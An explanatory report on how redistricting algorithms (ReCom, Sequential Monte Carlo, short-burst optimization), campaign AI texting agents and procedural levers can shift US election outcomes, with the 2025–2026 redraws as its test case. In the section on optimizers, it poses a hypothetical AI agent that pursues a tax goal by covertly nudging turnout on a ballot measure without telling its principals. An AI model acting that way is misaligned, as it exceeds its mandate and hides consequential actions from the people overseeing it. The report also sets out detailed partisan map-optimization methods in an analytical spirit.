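# How Optimizing Software and AI Agents Could Shift Election Results Through Maps, Turnout, Ballots and Voting Rules

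## Who sets election procedures and how they turn votes into seats

The result of an election depends on what voters want and on the procedure that turns their votes into winners. Officials divide a state into districts, lay out the ballot and set the registration deadline. Campaigns choose which supporters to call in the last week. Each of these choices is a *lever*, which in this report means a procedural choice that can change who takes office without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates.

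Four ways of shifting election results matter most in the United States. A map, or plan, assigns every part of a state to a district. Turnout work means calling, texting and knocking on doors to get particular people to vote. Election offices lay out ballots, choose polling places and keep the voter lists. Voting rules cover matters such as registration deadlines, identification at the polls and voting by mail.

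Under the Constitution, the states make their own election rules. Congress can pass laws that bind every state, but it rarely agrees on broad ones. In *Evidence vs. Hyperbole*, the political scientists Grimmer and Hersh (2024) point to a problem specific to election law, which is that lawmakers stand for election under the rules they write. They may sincerely want high participation or cheap and secure elections, but they also have a reason to favour themselves.

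| Lever | What someone has to choose | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Which district each neighbourhood belongs to | State legislatures in most states; commissions in some; courts when a map breaks the law |
| Turnout work | Whom to contact, how and when | Campaigns, parties and outside groups |
| Ballots, polling places, voter lists | Order and layout of contests, location of polling places, upkeep of the rolls | State and county officials, or town officials in New England |
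| Voting rules | Registration, identification, early and mail voting | State legislatures and governors, sometimes voters directly, and Congress for some national minimums |

### Who holds each lever

States normally redraw their district maps every ten years, after the census. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Redistricting Commissions for Congressional Districts* (2026), commissions had the main responsibility in 11 of the 44 states that had more than one House seat after the 2020 census. Legislatures led in most of the others, sometimes with a commission in a lesser role. In Iowa, nonpartisan legislative staff draft the map and the legislature votes on it. In Connecticut, Indiana and Ohio, a commission can step in if the legislature cannot agree on a map. State legislative maps can follow a different procedure. Loyola Law School's *Who draws the lines* lists eight states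 with a backup procedure for drawing them.

Commissions are not necessarily independent of politics. Many states bar sitting officials and lobbyists from serving, but some do not, and party leaders in the legislature often help pick the members. As a result, commissions tend to balance the two parties' interests rather than exclude them.

Different groups decided the new House maps in different states in 2025 and 2026. According to *A state-by-state guide to the redistricting fight* (Lieb, 2026), lawmakers drew a new map in Texas, voters approved one in California, a mostly Republican panel adopted one in Ohio, and a judge imposed one in Utah. Virginia's voters also approved a map, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down because lawmakers had violated the state constitution in putting the proposal on the ballot. Federal law leaves states free to draw maps for party advantage.

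No public office controls turnout work. Candidates, parties, unions and advocacy groups decide whom to contact, within the limits of campaign and election law, and can change their plans overnight without a legislature's vote.

Running elections is the most decentralized of the four. The Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that offers guidance to election offices but does not regulate them, counts more than 10,000 election jurisdictions in *Who is in charge of elections in my state*. The smallest have a few hundred registered voters and the largest more than five million. The National Association of Counties (NACo, 2025) reports that counties have the primary responsibility in 36 states and oversee over 100,000 polling places. States typically decide policy and localities carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State and Local Role in Election Administration*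 (2019). For instance, a state may issue general guidelines on ballot design and leave the layout to a county clerk. In about a third of states, two or more local offices share the local work.

Legislatures and governors set most voting rules, though voters can overrule them in some states. Nevada's governor vetoed automatic voter registration after the legislature passed it, but 60% of voters approved it in a 2018 ballot measure. After a federal court struck down North Carolina's photo identification law in 2016, the legislature proposed a new requirement as a constitutional amendment, which voters approved by 55% to 45%. Congress has added some national requirements, such as a 1993 law that makes motor vehicle offices offer voter registration.

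Whether a president has any power over election procedures came into dispute in 2026. In March President Trump signed an order for federal lists of eligible voters and told the Postal Service to deliver mail ballots only to people on them. A judge in Massachusetts blocked the order, ruling that the Constitution gives the president no specific powers over elections, according to Roll Call's *Judge blocks Trump order to restrict mail voting* (2026). In August the Supreme Court sided with the administration, but it ruled only that the states that had sued had no right to do so and left open whether the order was legal, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on mail voting restrictions* (2026). In September an appeals court upheld a block on the order while the Supreme Court was considering the matter, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court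 hands Trump a loss on mail voting* (2026).

One actor therefore rarely controls all four levers. A party comes closest when it has a *trifecta*, meaning the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. It can then write the voting rules and, in most states, draw the map, while its candidates run their own turnout work. But county and town officials, some of them from the other party, still lay out the ballots and choose the polling places. Delaware is an exception because the state conducts all elections, but it has only one House seat and so no congressional map to draw.

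Trifectas are nonetheless common. Counts from the day after the November 2026 elections put the Democrats on course for 22 and the Republicans for 18 (Pantazi, 2026, *75% of Americans could have a Democratic governor*). On the same counts, a combined swing of 5,000 votes across six states would have given the Democrats six more legislative chambers, so shifting only a few thousand votes can decide which party draws the next map.

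### Vote share, seat share, swing and undervote

Analysts use a few standard measures to compare a map's results from one year to the next. One is the *two-party vote share*, which is one major party's votes divided by the votes of both major parties. If Democrats get 480,000 votes, Republicans 460,000 and minor parties 60,000, the Democrats have 48% of all votes but a two-party share of 480,000 / 940,000, or about 51.1%. Leaving out minor parties makes it easier to compare elections with different numbers of candidates.

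*Seat share* is the fraction of seats a party wins. Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats in November 2026, a seat share of about 59%, according to the count cited in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026). Seat share need not match vote share, because a district elects one member whether the winner gets 51% or 90% of the vote.

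*Swing* is the change in two-party vote share between elections. To estimate how a map would behave in a better or worse year, analysts often assume that every district swings by the same amount. If a party's shares in five equal districts are 32, 47, 51, 53 and 67%, it has half the votes and three of the five seats. If it loses four points in every district, its shares become 28, 43, 47, 49 and 63%, and it keeps only one seat. Its vote share has fallen by four points and its seat share by 40. Real districts never swing by exactly the same amount, and the assumption works best for small swings.

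An *undervote* is a ballot that leaves a contest blank. Suppose 1,000 people turn out to vote, and 510 prefer Adams while 490 prefer Baker. If 30 Adams supporters overlook the contest because it is at the bottom of a crowded column, Baker wins 490 to 480, even though turnout and voters' preferences are unchanged.

### Packing and cracking on a grid of 25 voters

A hypothetical state with 25 voters shows how a district map can affect an election. The voters are arranged in a five-by-five square, with ten Party A voters on the left and fifteen Party B voters on the right. The state must be divided into five connected districts of five voters each.

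If each row is a district, every district has two A voters and three B voters, so B wins all five seats with 60% of the vote. If each column is a district, A wins two seats and B wins three, in proportion to their votes. The third map below shows each voter's party letter and district number.

```
A1  A1  B1  B1  B4
A1  A2  B2  B2  B4
A2  A2  B4  B4  B4
A3  A3  B5  B5  B5
A3  A3  B3  B5  B5
```

Party A now wins districts 1 and 2 by 3 to 2 and district 3 by 4 to 1. Party B wins districts 4 and 5 by 5 to 0. Party A wins 60% of the seats with 40% of the votes, although no voter has moved or switched parties.

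Two techniques produce this result. *Packing* concentrates opponents in a few districts, where they win by far more than they need. Ten of the fifteen B voters are in districts 4 and 5, though six would have been enough to win both. *Cracking* splits the remaining opponents among the other districts so that they lose there. The other five B voters are split among districts 1, 2 and 3 and win none of them.

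Party A's ten voters can win at most three seats, because each seat takes three votes. Nine voters, or 36% of the 25, would have been enough. In districts with many thousands of voters, the threshold for three seats out of five falls to just over 30%, with a bare majority in each of three districts and no votes in the other two. With a great many districts and equal turnout in all of them, just over a quarter of the vote could in principle win a majority of seats. A sensible mapmaker would not aim for that, because a party with bare majorities loses them in a bad year. In the grid, if one A voter in district 1 and another in district 2 change sides, A drops from three seats to one.

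The grid also shows that a lopsided result does not prove a partisan motive. A mapmaker who knew nothing about the parties but drew straight horizontal districts would have given B every seat. A *partisan gerrymander* is a plan drawn to win one party more seats than plans drawn without that aim would give it, so identifying one requires comparing it with those other plans. The five-by-five grid can be divided into five connected districts of equal size in 4,006 ways, few enough to list. A real state has thousands of precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes, and far too many possible maps for any computer to list.

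### Optimizers and whose aim they serve

An *optimizer* is a person, a program or a combination of the two that searches for the choice that scores best on some measure. It has an objective, a set of choices, constraints on those choices, and feedback on how well each one does. For someone drawing the third map, the objective is to win seats for Party A, and the choices are the ways to assign the 25 voters to districts. The constraints are that the five districts must be connected and equal in size, and the feedback is the number of seats Party A would win under each plan.

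Maps, campaigns and voting rules differ in how much feedback they provide. A mapmaker can score a plan in moments by adding up old precinct results, before anyone votes under it. A campaign can see replies to its messages quickly, but it learns who voted only after the election. Legislators who change a voting rule get the poorest feedback. Grimmer and Hersh argue that the partisan effects of most such rules are so small that lawmakers could hardly predict them even if party advantage were their only motive. A rule might change whether a few thousand people in a million vote, and those people will include supporters of both parties. More computing power does little good if an optimizer cannot tell better choices from worse ones, which is a reason to expect it to help more with maps than with voting rules.

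It also matters who set the objective. Often a person sets it and uses software as a tool. Thomas Hofeller, a Republican consultant, drew the lines of North Carolina's 2016 congressional map, using a computer program for the arithmetic and past election results as a guide to how each area would vote. The court record in *Rucho v. Common Cause* shows that legislative leaders had told him to aim for ten Republicans and three Democrats.

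A person can also delegate more of the work to an AI agent, a program that takes many steps by itself to carry out the person's aim. Campaigns did this with voter contact in the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes agents that hold thousands of text conversations a day, using material the campaign has approved. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, who is "personally pretty against AI" and found the decision hard. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that the companies selling such systems also collect the answers to shape later messages, which is feedback in the sense above. Conversations about police reform or taxes concern opinion more than turnout, so these reports document delegation to agents but are only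 weak evidence about the levers.

The last possibility is an agent that pursues an electoral result nobody asked for. For example, a company might tell an agent to reduce its tax bill. The agent could find a tax measure on the county ballot and, without telling anyone, start reminding the people most likely to oppose it to vote. The company would never have chosen to influence an election. This possibility is hypothetical, and no evidence comparable to the North Carolina court file or the campaigns' own accounts of their texting supports it. To confirm a real case, an investigator would need the agent's instructions as well as its actions, because an agent that breaks the law after a candidate tells it to win is still serving the candidate's aim, even if the candidate dislikes its methods.

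## How algorithms search for district maps

A computer can list and score all 4,006 maps of the 25-voter state. For a real state, the usual method is to start from one legal map and change it at random, thousands of times. Researchers keep all the results to see what ordinary maps look like, while a party that wants seats keeps making changes to the best map found so far.

### A state as a graph

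Both kinds of search begin by representing the state as a *graph*, a set of points with lines between some of them. Each point stands for a precinct and is labeled with the precinct's population and its votes in past elections. A line joins two precincts that share a border. A plan gives every precinct a district number.

A valid plan meets two conditions. Each district must be connected, so that someone could travel between any two of its precincts along the lines without leaving the district. The districts must also have nearly equal populations. If a state has N people and k districts, and the mapmaker allows a deviation of ε, each district must have between (1 − ε)N/k and (1 + ε)N/k people. With six million people, ten districts and a 1% deviation, the range is 594,000 to 606,000 people.

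Even this simple model requires decisions, such as whether two precincts on opposite banks of a river are neighbours. O'Sullivan, Imai and McCartan (2026) note in *Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for Redistricting Simulation* that some jurisdictions count two areas as adjacent if a ferry connects them.

Most states have five to ten thousand precincts, according to DeFord, Duchin and Solomon (2019), in *Recombination*. They use Minnesota to show how quickly the number of plans grows. Each state Senate district there consists of two neighbouring House districts. If all 134 House districts stay as they are, there are still 6,156,723,718,225,577,984 ways to pair them into 67 Senate districts. If mapmakers redraw the House districts too, DeFord and colleagues think 10^100 would be a reasonable guess for the total. Levin (2023), in *The Rise of the Hal-mander*, cites Micah Altman's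 calculation for California, which used small census areas instead of precincts and found that a program checking every possible plan since the beginning of the universe would still be running.

### One ReCom step

DeFord and colleagues introduced *ReCom*, short for recombination, a method for moving from one valid plan to another. Each step merges two neighbouring districts and splits the combined area into two new districts of equal population.

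Take the third map of the 25-voter state, in which Party A wins three of the five seats. Suppose the program picks districts 1 and 2. It merges them into a region of ten voters, six for Party A and four for Party B. Then it draws a random *spanning tree*, which is a set of lines that connects all ten points without forming a loop. This is one of the possible trees:

```
A---A---B   B
|       |   |
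A---A   B---B
    |
A---A
```

Because a tree has no loops, removing any line leaves exactly two connected pieces. The program looks for a line whose removal leaves two pieces of equal population. In this tree, only the line between the two A voters in the top row qualifies. Removing it produces one district of five A voters and another of one A voter and four B voters. Party A used to win both districts by 3 to 2, but now it wins only one, and its total falls from three seats to two.

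If no line gives a balanced cut, the program draws another tree. If several do, it picks one at random. None of these steps uses voting data, so a ReCom walk is not designed to favour either party.

Drawing districts from random spanning trees favours compact ones, because a compact district contains many more possible trees than a thin, winding one. DeFord and colleagues estimate that a narrow neck of two or three precincts makes a district roughly ten to thirty times less likely. This is convenient because most states ask for compact districts.

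The older method, which DeFord and colleagues call Flip, moves one precinct at a time across a district border. To compare it with ReCom, they divided a 100-by-100 grid into ten districts and gave one party 40% of the cells. In one version its voters filled the top 40 rows, and in the other the leftmost 40 columns. Turning the grid on its side makes the two versions identical, so a good sampler should give the same answer for both. After a million steps, Flip's plans gave the party mostly four seats in one version and none in the other, because Flip had barely moved from its starting plan. After only 10,000 steps, ReCom's plans gave the party three, four or five seats in both versions. On real states, tens of thousands of ReCom steps gave stable results and took between a few hours and a few days on a laptop.

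ReCom could in principle also get stuck, because it makes progress only when the random tree has a balanced cut. *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* (2026) describes plans that would stall it, in which every pair of districts that could merge forms a region whose trees rarely split evenly.

### Sequential Monte Carlo and what an ensemble represents

ReCom alters a finished plan. *Sequential Monte Carlo*, the other common method, builds thousands of plans from nothing, side by side. O'Sullivan and colleagues illustrate their version of it with Iowa, which has four congressional districts made of whole counties. The program starts with a large number of blank maps of the state and then works in rounds:

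1. It picks one of the current maps at random, with a higher chance for maps that have a higher weight.
2. It splits one region of that map in two at random. If the populations cannot work out, it discards the result and picks again.
3. It gives the new map a weight, which corrects for the fact that random splitting produces some maps too often and others too rarely.
4. It repeats these steps until it has as many new maps as it started with, and begins the next round.

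Iowa needs three rounds, while Pennsylvania's House of Representatives, with 203 districts, needs 202. Over that many rounds, most of the surviving maps can descend from a few early ones. To restore variety, O'Sullivan and colleagues add merge-and-split steps like ReCom's between the rounds.

Either method produces an *ensemble*, a large sample of plans that meet the stated rules. What the sample represents depends on how likely the method is to draw each plan. O'Sullivan and colleagues write that probability as

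probability of a plan ∝ exp(−J) × τ₁^ρ × τ₂^ρ × … × τₖ^ρ

Here τ₁ is the number of spanning trees of district 1, and so on for the others. Compact districts tend to have more spanning trees, so compact plans score higher. The number ρ sets how much compactness counts. J is a penalty for anything else the analyst wants to discourage, such as splitting counties, and an infinite penalty rules a plan out. Setting ρ to 1 makes the calculation much faster, but O'Sullivan and colleagues stress that there is no normative reason to prefer this value.

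An ensemble therefore shows what maps would look like if someone followed these rules, with these weights, and considered nothing else. It does not count every legal map equally, which would be less useful because the great majority of possible plans have long, tangled districts that no legislature would adopt. It also does not show what a typical legislature would draw. But it does supply the comparison that the definition of a partisan gerrymander requires, and experts have used it that way in court.

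### From typical maps to extreme ones

Random sampling mostly produces typical maps, so it is a poor way for a party to find one that wins it as many seats as possible. An alternative is hill climbing, which takes random steps but accepts a new plan only if it scores at least as well as the old one. This search can reach a plan that no single step improves, even though much better plans exist elsewhere. *The Promise of Computational Redistricting* (Amunson, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares this to climbing Mount Whitney in California. Hardly any hiker could reach the top by walking only uphill, because most routes also go down at some point.

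A *biased random walk* deals with this by sometimes accepting a worse plan. It accepts any step that raises the score or leaves it unchanged, and it accepts a step that lowers the score with a fixed probability, such as one in eight. *Simulated annealing* accepts almost any step at first, to explore widely, and then lowers that probability as the search goes on.

Neither method can make up for a poor way of moving between plans. DeFord and colleagues used annealing with Flip steps to look for compact maps of Tennessee and Kentucky. The districts grew long tendrils into each other during the lenient phase, then the tendrils shrank back when the rules tightened. After 500,000 steps, both maps were close to their starting versions.

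Cannon, Goldbloom-Helzner and colleagues (2020) proposed a third method in *Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts*. It is very simple:

```
best = any valid plan
repeat thousands of times:
    current = best
    seen = [best]
    repeat 10 times:
        current = one random ReCom step from current
        add current to seen
    best = the plan in seen with the highest score
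           (if several tie, the most recent one)
```

The search can move to worse plans within a burst, but at the end of the burst it returns to the best plan it has seen. Many plans have the same score, so the search breaks ties by taking the most recent plan, which keeps it moving among them. The score can be anything a program can calculate from a plan. To look for a partisan gerrymander, the program adds up past votes in each district and counts the seats the party would win.

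### The Louisiana House test

Cannon and colleagues instead searched for maps of the 105-seat Louisiana House of Representatives with as many majority-Black districts as possible. They chose this objective because plaintiffs in Voting Rights Act cases typically show that a map could have contained more districts with a minority population above 50%. They counted a district as majority-Black if Black residents were more than half of its voting-age population. Black residents made up about 30% of Louisiana's voting-age population, and the map in force had 28 majority-Black districts.

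The researchers ran each version of the search ten times, with 100,000 ReCom steps per run. Districts could differ from the ideal population by up to 4.5%, and a limit on the length of district borders kept the plans from becoming too irregular.

| Search | What it does with a plan that scores lower | Most majority-Black districts found |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased random walk | Always moves to it | 18 to 21 |
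| Biased random walk | Moves to it with probability 1/4, 1/8 or 1/16 | Fewer than 28 on average |
| Short bursts | Moves to it within a burst, then restarts from the best plan | Up to 33 |

A typical plan from the unbiased walk had about 13 majority-Black districts. The map in force already had far more, and the biased walks usually failed to match it. Short bursts found up to six more majority-Black districts than a biased walk of the same length, and most of that lead appeared within about 10,000 steps.

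The number of steps in a burst made little difference. Every run with bursts of 2, 5, 10 or 25 steps beat every biased walk. Bursts of 10 had the highest average, but Cannon and colleagues could not distinguish them statistically from bursts of similar length. Only bursts of 200 steps did no better than the strongest biased walk.

To find out why, the researchers tried some simpler searches. In the simplest one, a point moves up or down a line with equal probability, and its height is its score. A ten-step burst then peaks about 2.1 steps above its start on average, so short bursts climb as fast as a walk that steps up about 60% of the time. This search therefore doesn't explain their advantage. In real maps, though, the more majority-Black districts a plan has, the harder it is to add another. When the researchers made upward steps rarer the higher the point climbed, short bursts won clearly,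 because they kept their gains while a biased walk kept slipping back.

In that model, however, shorter bursts always did better than longer ones, unlike in Louisiana. So the researchers built a third model with a bottleneck, where the search had to pass through seven low-scoring points to reach the high-scoring ones. Pure hill climbing and bursts shorter than the bottleneck never got across, but all 100 runs with bursts of 20 reached the highest score.

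Cannon and colleagues tentatively suggest that short bursts hold on to gains better, longer bursts get past bottlenecks, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in Louisiana. They say they have no evidence to verify this. Bottlenecks may have mattered less than this explanation implies, because even the shortest bursts in their Louisiana test, which amount to hill climbing that accepts ties, beat every biased walk.

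The advantage also depended on having room to improve. In the Texas House, where the searches found between one and six majority-Black districts, the methods' results overlapped too much to tell them apart.

### Several goals at once

A mapmaker rarely has a single goal. A party may want to win seats while also keeping districts compact and splitting few counties, either to comply with state law or to avoid attention. A mapmaker can combine these goals into a single score, but then someone has to decide how many split counties to accept for each extra seat before seeing which maps are possible.

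*Finding Pareto Efficient Redistricting Plans with Short Bursts* (McCartan, 2024) extends the method so that nobody has to decide in advance how to weigh the goals against each other. One plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose plan X wins seven seats with a compactness score of 0.30, plan Y wins seven seats with 0.25, and plan Z wins eight seats with 0.20. Plan X dominates Y, so the program discards Y. It keeps X and Z because neither dominates the other. Plans that no other plan dominates make up the *Pareto frontier*, the set of best available trade-offs.

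The program starts each burst from a plan picked at random from the frontier found so far. After the burst, it adds the new plans to the frontier and removes any that another plan dominates. A person can then choose from the final list.

McCartan tested this on Iowa's four congressional districts, with compactness and population equality as the two goals. The program ran for up to 10,000 bursts of ten steps. In the 11 plans it returned, the two goals hardly conflicted except at the extremes. As in Louisiana, burst length made little difference, and ten separate runs gave very similar frontiers. Iowa is an easy case, though, with 99 counties and four districts. With more goals the frontier grows quickly, so each part of it gets fewer bursts and improves more slowly.

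If the goals were seats and compactness, the same program would show a party how much compactness it must give up for each extra seat. A party that knew how irregular a map the courts would accept could then pick the plan with the most seats within that limit.

### What the search cannot guarantee

None of these methods can prove that it has found the best plan. For the 25-voter grid, simple counting proves that Party A cannot win more than three seats, but when a search on a real state stops improving, it may have reached the maximum or may be stuck on a plan that falls short of it.

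*Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric* (Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett, 2024) shows that a search can miss the best map in practice. The study used short bursts to maximize the number of seats a party would win, with and without a limit on how unfair the map could look on a standard measure. A limit can only remove options, so the best map without it must be at least as good. But in three cases the search found one more seat with the limit than without it. In the Texas House, for example, it found 58 Democratic seats without the limit and 59 with one of the limits, so the unlimited search had missed at least one seat. These runs were only 5,000 steps long, a twentieth of the length of Cannon and colleagues' runs.

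Researchers deal with this by running longer searches and repeating them. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, used 30,000 bursts of ten steps for each quantity, repeated the experiments, and still could not guarantee that it had found the true maximum or minimum. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) uses short bursts to simulate a mapmaker trying to get close to the maximum, which is probably the best way to read such results. A determined mapmaker could do at least as well as the search did, and the true limit may be higher.

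There is a theoretical reason to doubt that any method could always do better. Levin cites work by Altman and others showing that most versions of the problem are *NP-hard*, so nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case across all inputs, including graphs that look nothing like a state. A party has only one state to divide, and it can use a very good map without proof that no better one exists. For example, Cannon and colleagues' 33 districts are a valid result even if 34 were possible.

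The more serious limit for a party is that the score relies on past votes. Ratliff and colleagues used a single past statewide election for each state, such as the 2014 Senate race in Texas. Every precinct votes on the same candidates in a statewide race, so uncontested seats do not distort the totals. Their choice of election hardly mattered because they wanted to test measures of unfairness, but it would matter a great deal to a party that has to win future elections.

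A search that only counts seats makes this problem worse. It scores a district won with 50.1% of the past vote the same as one won with 60%, so leaving a margin for error doesn't improve a map's score. Amunson and colleagues describe the same tendency with legal limits, where the search tends towards maps that barely satisfy each one. A careful party would count only districts it wins by several points, or score each plan against several past elections. Either change is easy to make, but it usually lowers the number of seats the party is projected to win.

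The search also leaves people to finish balancing the district populations. ReCom needs some slack in the population limits to move freely, so Ratliff and colleagues allowed deviations of 5% for congressional districts and 12% for state legislative ones. Real congressional districts are usually far closer to equal. DeFord and colleagues say a mapmaker can quickly fix the remaining differences by moving individual census blocks by hand, at least when the plan is already within 1%.

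### Forecasts for the maps after 2030

Amunson and colleagues write that the district maps made after the 2020 census were probably the last that political mapmakers drew by hand, one district at a time, and that after the 2030 census mapmakers may rely on algorithms instead. They estimate that an algorithm can produce thousands of good statewide maps in the time a person needs to draw a single district.

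The forecast comes from lawyers and consultants who have both direct experience and a clear interest, having worked for one side in the case that ended Wisconsin's Republican gerrymander. Their program combined ReCom, short bursts and a Pareto frontier, and one of its goals was to reduce the map's partisan effect. The state's Supreme Court never had to choose their map because Republican legislators passed the Democratic governor's proposal, partly because they had seen how the computer-drawn map would hurt them, according to press reports.

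Wisconsin's 2011 Republican map is also a reason for caution about how much the new tools add. Amunson and colleagues call it one of the most extreme partisan gerrymanders in American history, and it predates the methods they describe, so skilled people with ordinary mapping software could already do a great deal. The clearest gains from a search are speed and the ability to meet many requirements at once. It is less clear whether a search also produces maps that win more seats than a skilled consultant's would.

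Two years earlier, Levin had warned that a party could choose the rules and weights that suit it and then present the result as the output of a neutral program. Levin coined the word "hal-mander" for a gerrymander by algorithm, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Cannon and colleagues had also acknowledged that short bursts could be used to gerrymander, though they were confident that comparison with a neutral ensemble would show the result to be an outlier.

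Levin's main example is North Carolina in 2019, after a state court had struck down the legislative maps. Legislators ranked a large set of computer-generated maps on traditional criteria and used a state lottery machine to choose among the top five, so the draw was random only among maps their ranking had selected. They then made a few changes, such as separating incumbents who had ended up in the same district. According to the plaintiffs, the final House map had fewer Democratic-leaning seats than about 95% of a set of simulated maps. The court accepted the map anyway, finding it reasonable to rely on the process. The plaintiffs' figure does not show whether the ranking, the draw or the later changes caused the tilt.

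## How many seats optimized maps have won

A search that maximizes only the number of seats leaves no margin for error, so its map can win the most seats in an ordinary year and lose nearly all of them in a bad one. A party drawing a map therefore has to decide how many seats to try for.

### Seats against safety

Suppose a party has 55% of the two-party vote in a state with ten equal districts. If a mapmaker gives every district the same mix of voters, the party wins all ten with 55%, but it loses all ten if every district swings against it by more than five points. A more cautious mapmaker packs opponents into two districts, where the party gets only 20%. The party then has 63.75% in each of the other eight, because (8 × 63.75 + 2 × 20) / 10 = 55. It wins two fewer seats but keeps its eight until the swing passes 13.75 points.

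Which plan wins more seats depends on the swings the party expects. The table assumes that swings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four points, and it adds a middle plan that concedes one district.

| Plan | Largest swing it survives | Average seats if the expected swing is zero | Average seats if the party expects to lose three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten districts at 55% | 5 points | 8.9 | 6.9 |
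| Nine at 58.9%, one at 20% | 8.9 points | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Eight at 63.75%, two at 20% | 13.75 points | 8.0 | 8.0 |

If good and bad years are equally likely, a party that concedes two districts wins almost a full seat fewer on average. If the party expects to lose three points, the ten-seat plan is the worst of the three. A president's party should normally expect a midterm loss. It has lost House seats in every midterm for two decades, according to ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026).

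Results can differ greatly from these averages. The ten-seat plan yields ten seats or none, and a map normally stays in force for five House elections. After a six-point swing against it, the party would have 49% of the vote and no seats. A gerrymander is called a *dummymander* when it spreads the party's voters so thin that a swing turns the map against the party that drew it. Because real districts do not all swing alike, a party with a thin map usually loses some of its seats rather than all at once.

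Maps that spread a party's voters thinly to win more seats often succeed. For the 2022 elections, Republicans mostly locked in safe seats, while Democrats in Illinois, Nevada, New Mexico and Oregon drew as many Democratic-leaning seats as they could. Democrats won 24 of the 25 seats they had drawn for themselves, according to the Cook Political Report analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Didn’t Hurt House Democrats Overall* (2023). But although 2022 was a midterm under a Democratic president, there was no large swing against Democrats, so the results don't show how well those maps would hold up in one.

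### Optimal gerrymandering under uncertainty

*Optimal Gerrymandering* (Friedman and Holden, 2008) models a mapmaker who can put any voter in any district but has only an imperfect signal of each voter's preferences. The best plan is the one that wins the most seats on average. Friedman and Holden showed that, if the signal is good enough, this is never the traditional plan of packing the fiercest opponents together and spreading supporters evenly over the other districts.

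The best plan instead pairs groups of voters from opposite ends of the electorate. The first district combines the party's most loyal supporters with a slightly smaller group of its strongest opponents. The second combines the next group from each end, and so on, until the last district gets the voters in the middle. Few people in the first district change their minds, so its 52 loyal supporters outvote its 48 strong opponents in almost any year, and the party wastes those opponents' votes without conceding a seat.

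Kolotilin and Wolitzky show in *The Economics of Partisan Gerrymandering* that the best strategy depends on what the mapmaker is most uncertain about. If it is how far the whole electorate will swing, matching slices is best. If it is which individuals will support the party, it is best to pack opponents and combine the remaining voters, which is close to ordinary packing and cracking.

The difference comes from how reliably the "loyal supporters" vote for the party. Suppose the mapmaker can identify them only roughly, and they vote for the party 70% of the time, while fierce opponents do so 5% of the time. In a district with 52 of the first group and 48 of the second, the party loses with about 39% of the vote. Fierce opponents lower the party's share in any district, so the mapmaker does better to confine them to a few conceded districts.

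Kolotilin and Wolitzky estimated the two kinds of uncertainty from precinct returns in recent House elections. They found that uncertainty about individuals dominated and that traditional packing and cracking was approximately optimal. This fits the data mapmakers have, since ballots are secret and a precinct that votes 70% for one party still contains many opponents. A mapmaker who could predict individuals' votes much better would have more reason to match slices. Neither model includes the geographic limits on real districts.

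### The redrawing of 2025 and 2026

The maps drawn for the 2026 midterms tested how many seats a party can try to gain before a bad year puts them at risk. People drew them with political aims, and the results are better evidence about that trade-off than about any particular search method. In the summer of 2025, President Trump urged Republican states to redraw their House maps mid-decade, and Texas went first. According to ABC News, Republicans thought by June 2026 that they could win as many as 16 more seats from new maps in eight states. Democrats hoped for up to six more from new maps in California and Utah. Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee moved to redraw their maps after *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 Supreme Court decision that weakened the Voting Rights Act.

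Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* measures how redrawing changed the national margin, the gap between the parties' vote shares, that Democrats need to win a House majority. Before the redrawing, Democrats needed to improve on Kamala Harris's 2024 margin by 3.1 points. Afterwards they needed to improve on it by 4.9. Harris lost the national vote by 1.5 points, so the lead Democrats needed rose from about 1.6 to 3.4 points. The number of districts she carried fell from 205 to 200 under the new maps. Democrats needed a larger lead in 2012, about 5.6 points, under the post-2010 maps.

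*Some votes are more equal than others* (Schoof, 2026) compared every state's map with neutral computer-drawn maps and estimated, before the election, that the district lines would gain Republicans 22 seats and Democrats 12. The Republicans' net advantage of ten seats includes the effect of older gerrymanders as well as new ones.

Forecasters disagreed about how safe the new Republican seats were. Decision Desk HQ's *Don't be a dummy about 2026 gerrymandering*, written when Republicans had redrawn four maps, argued that a backfire was unlikely. Many of the new seats leaned Republican by about ten points or more, and in midterms from 2006 to 2022 the opposition party had won only about one in ten such seats. The 55% districts in the example above also have a ten-point lead.

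The same map can look safe or risky depending on which past election is used to judge it. Judged by 2024 presidential votes alone, the new maps cut the number of competitive districts from two to none in Texas and from five to one in Florida. Rodden's *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?* did not rely on 2024 alone and found an increase from two to four in both states. In North Carolina, the number rose from three to four.

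The man who redrew Texas's congressional map told Birenbaum (2026), in *How Texas Republicans’ 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short*, that the goal was to make the targeted seats "winnable under the right circumstances", a much weaker aim than making them safe. The map was also a bet on Latino voters, who had moved towards Trump in 2024, and the bet failed.

### November 2026 against the targets

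Democrats won at least 257 House seats, up from 215 in 2024. *Why Did Republican Redistricting Fail to Stop the Blue Wave?* (Greene, 2026) calls this the biggest blue wave in 50 years. A majority takes 218 seats, so Republicans lost the House despite the new maps.

The maps also did not deliver most of the individual districts they were drawn to win. The table combines the list of targeted districts in Oppenheim (2026), *Who won the redistricting war?*, with later results and the state totals in Bisognano (2026), *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump’s Gerrymandering Scheme*.

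| State | Seats the party hoped to gain | Targeted seats it won | Net change in its seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 Republican | 1 | −1 |
| Florida | 4 Republican | 0 | 0 |
| Ohio | 2 Republican | 0 | −3 |
| North Carolina | 1 Republican | 0 | −6 |
| Alabama | 1 Republican | 0 | 0 |
| Tennessee | 1 Republican | 1 | 0 |
| Louisiana | 1 Republican | Went to a runoff | Went to a runoff |
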